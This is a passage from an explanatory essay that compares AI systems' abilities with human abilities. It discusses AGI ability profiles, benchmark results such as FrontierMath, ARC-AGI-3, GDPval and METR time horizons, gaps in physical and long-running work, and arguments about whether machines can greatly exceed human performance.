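| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 10 |
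| Speed | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 100 |

GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 on this list because it scores higher on seven abilities and the same on the other three. GPT-5 doesn't dominate the educated adult, and the adult can't be shown to dominate GPT-5, because the scale stops at the adult's level. A model that knew a hundred times as much as any professor would still score 10 for general knowledge. The total therefore measures how many human abilities a system has, but not how far it exceeds people on any of them.

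The zero is for storing new long-term memories. Training fixes a language model's parameters, and ordinary use doesn't change them, so the model can't recall on Tuesday what a user explained on Monday unless another program saves it and feeds it back in. Henry Molaison, an American, lost much the same ability in 1953, when a surgeon removed parts of his brain to treat epilepsy. He could hold a conversation and scored above average on an IQ test, but he couldn't remember people he had met that morning and needed care for the rest of his life.

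*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* applies its argument against plain averages to these scores. No educated adult has a profile like GPT-5's, even though its average of 57 suggests more than half of an educated adult's ability. With a geometric mean, GPT-5's zero would make its overall score zero, the same as GPT-4's, just as multiplying scores put Einstein level with a toddler in the earlier example.

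*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the 2025 systems don't meet the definition, because the definition requires parity across the full profile. It also notes that the definition doesn't settle whether a system passes if it performs well only when told what to do, though an educated adult is usually expected to notice some tasks unprompted.

The list also leaves out part of human ability. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory domains from the theory, including smell, touch and control of movement. A system without a body could therefore get a perfect score.

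### High and low scores side by side

These scores are from 2025, and some of the gaps have closed since. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. GPT-5.5 solved 35.4 per cent of them in April 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* claims 98 per cent for its successor in September. Epoch AI corrected the problem set in between, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but it now considers the set saturated, meaning that the best models all score too high to be told apart. However, the set tests the ability to find answers that someone else already knows, which is a different skill from choosing a question worth years of research.

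In ARC-AGI-3, a test most people find much easier, players face small, unfamiliar games without instructions and work out the rules by trying things. People can solve every game. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored Astra at 62.7 per cent with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, it scored Astra at 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, the running record from which it works. Greg Kamradt of the foundation reports that Astra beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96 per cent of levels.

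The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the fair figure for comparing one company's model with another's. The 99.9 per cent score is the better measure of what Astra can do with good equipment. Neither score shows that Astra could learn an unfamiliar job as easily as an unfamiliar game.

Scoring rules can create a similar gap. OSWorld-Verified tests whether a model can operate a real computer, for example by editing a file or changing a setting. A program checks the state of the computer at the end, so a model that gets nine steps right and the tenth wrong usually gets no credit. GPT-5.5 scored 78.7 per cent. People scored about 72 per cent on the original version of the test, and most of them didn't know the software well.

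Artificial Analysis uses an equally strict rule for GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over professional documents, and Astra met every criterion on only 31 per cent of attempts. A model could score that low and still meet most of the criteria. If it met each of ten independent criteria 89 per cent of the time, it would meet all ten on 31 per cent of attempts. Which percentage is more useful depends on who will catch the mistakes. An editor can fix one bad paragraph, but one wrong figure in a tax return may cost as much as five wrong ones.

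METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures reliability by timing skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then estimating the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. For Claude Opus 4.5, its first estimate, in late 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent.

METR assumes that the odds of success fall as a power of the task's length. If *T* is the 50 per cent length, the odds of completing a task of length *t* are (*T*/*t*)ᵇ to 1. An 80 per cent chance of success at 27 minutes, or odds of 4 to 1, implies that *b* is about 0.58, which gives a length of about 7 minutes for 90 per cent reliability. Newer models can do much longer tasks, so these figures are out of date, but someone who needs a task done nearly every time can still delegate far less than the 50 per cent length suggests.

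This pattern doesn't hold for the freelance projects, where the Center for AI Safety found that AI systems were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken people longer. Models quickly finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they still can't do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time video game.

### Physical and long-running work

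The evidence is thinnest for physical work. GDPval includes registered nurses, but tests them on tasks such as writing a care plan. No grader compares how well a model and a nurse lift a patient or find a vein. The freelance projects exclude physical labour, and the ten-ability profile excludes movement and touch. GDPval also covers only 44 of the 831 occupations in the pay data OpenAI used, so it leaves out most kinds of paid work.

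This may be a gap in the tests rather than a demonstrated weakness in machines. Machines have outlifted people for centuries, and factory robots weld more accurately than people do, but each of these machines does a narrow job in a place that engineers have arranged for it. A plumber works in a different kitchen every day, and none of the tests in this section measures whether a machine could do the same.

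AI systems are also mostly untested on work that lasts months. GDPval's longest tasks would take a professional several weeks, but the model receives all the information at the start and submits its work once. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave the models less context, performance fell. The freelance projects exclude work that requires contact with the client or whose results take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. Running a school involves both kinds of work. A head teacher who makes a bad appointment in September is still dealing with it in March, and has to remember why the better candidate turned the job down.

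### Which gaps limit the rest

Some low scores matter more than others because more tasks depend on the missing ability. A system that can't check its own work is worse at nearly everything, while lacking a sense of smell doesn't affect its accounting.

In the original GDPval study, for example, more than half of the PDF files that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares, and 86 per cent of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. The researchers then told it to turn its files into images and look at them. It went from doing this in 15 per cent of attempts to 97 per cent. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell to 64 per cent, and the model's win rate rose by five percentage points. GPT-5 could already see well enough to find the squares, but it had rarely looked. A few lines of instructions removed that bottleneck, but they were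 not enough to fix the remaining PowerPoint errors.

Memory may be similar. The zero in GPT-5's profile would be crippling for a person who had to work alone, but other software can keep notes for a model, just as Molaison's carers kept track of his appointments. Astra's much higher score with OpenAI's context features suggests that such help can make a large difference within one game. It is less clear that notes can replace ten years of experience in a job, because much of what a person learns there is never written down. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend heavily on such unwritten knowledge.

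Failures in the freelance projects also point to a few general weaknesses. Evaluators attributed 45.6 per cent of the early systems' failures to poor quality and 35.7 per cent to incomplete work, such as a video that stopped too soon. Technical problems such as corrupt files accounted for 17.6 per cent, and 14.8 per cent involved inconsistencies, such as a house that looked different from one view to the next. Some projects failed in several ways. People can easily notice most of these problems, so better vision and more careful checking could improve many kinds of project at once. The rise to 15.8 per cent fits that explanation, but the larger budgets and the added critic make it hard to tell how much the models themselves improved.

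### The limits of human performance

Even if all these gaps closed and machines matched people at every task, they might not be able to greatly exceed them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that people's limitations hold them back badly in relatively few real-world tasks. Chess is one, because a computer can search millions of positions. In many other tasks, such as political forecasting, they think trained people are already close to the best possible performance because the remaining errors are due to chance. They also think the fair comparison is between AI and people who work in teams and use tools.

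For example, suppose a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning an election. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), so lower is better. A perfect forecaster says 70 per cent and expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. A decent human forecaster who says 60 per cent expects 0.22. No intelligence could expect to do better than 0.21 without information that nobody has before the vote.

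But small differences in score can have large effects. If the betting market agrees with the human forecaster, a bet that pays $1 when the candidate wins costs 60 cents and is worth 70 cents on average. The perfect forecaster earns an average of nearly 17 per cent on such bets and can place thousands of them on different events. Similarly, a task with many steps can leave little room for improvement at each step but a lot overall. Someone who gets each of a hundred independent steps right 98 per cent of the time completes the whole sequence 13 per cent of the time. If they get each step right 99 per cent of the time, they complete it 37 per cent of the time.

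Machines can also be faster and cheaper than people at tasks they can't do better. OpenAI estimates that its models do GDPval tasks about 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts, but this leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting the work. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that this time uses up the savings. The freelance projects give that reply some support, since Fable 5's budget of up to $150 isn't far below the median freelancer's price of $200, and five out of six results weren't good enough to use.

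The tests can't settle the dispute. GDPval measures how often a model wins, not by how much, and the ten-ability scale stops at the level of an educated adult. FrontierMath is the best evidence that machines can do much better than most people at an intellectual task. But mathematics is more like chess than most work is, because its answers can be checked, and Narayanan and Kapoor never denied that such tasks exist. They doubt that those tasks include the ones that would let machines take control from people.

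Their objection is strongest against superintelligence as Yudkowsky and Soares define it, a system that no group of people could rival in any practically important domain. It is much weaker against the more modest claim that machines will surpass people at some skills of great practical importance, since machines could do that by being slightly better, far faster and available in millions of copies.

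### The record and the forecast

AI systems lead on many tested tasks. GPT-5.5 matched or beat experienced experts most of the time on well-specified professional tasks from 44 occupations, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year. But nobody has shown that AI systems lead on most skills that matter in practice. On complete freelance projects, the best system with published results failed 84 per cent of the time, and there are no comparable figures for most physical work or for responsibilities that last for months.

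The first half of premise 6, that AI systems are improving on an ever wider range of skills, is well supported for digital work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI suddenly masters a few narrow groups of tasks or improves gradually on many. Experienced workers provided over 60,000 evaluations of AI performance on more than 6,000 job tasks from O*NET, which showed mostly broad, gradual improvement. The study included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so the finding is limited to that kind of work.

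The claim that machines will eventually surpass people on skills of great practical importance is partly a forecast, and the same record can support very different dates. The best score on the freelance projects rose from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent in about eight months. If the score grew by the same factor of 6.3 again, it would reach 100 per cent in another eight months. If it instead kept rising by 13.3 percentage points every eight months, it would take a little over four years. Neither projection is very reliable, because the first projects completed may have been the easiest and the testers changed the budgets along the way. Even a score of 100 per cent would not cover physical work such as plumbing.
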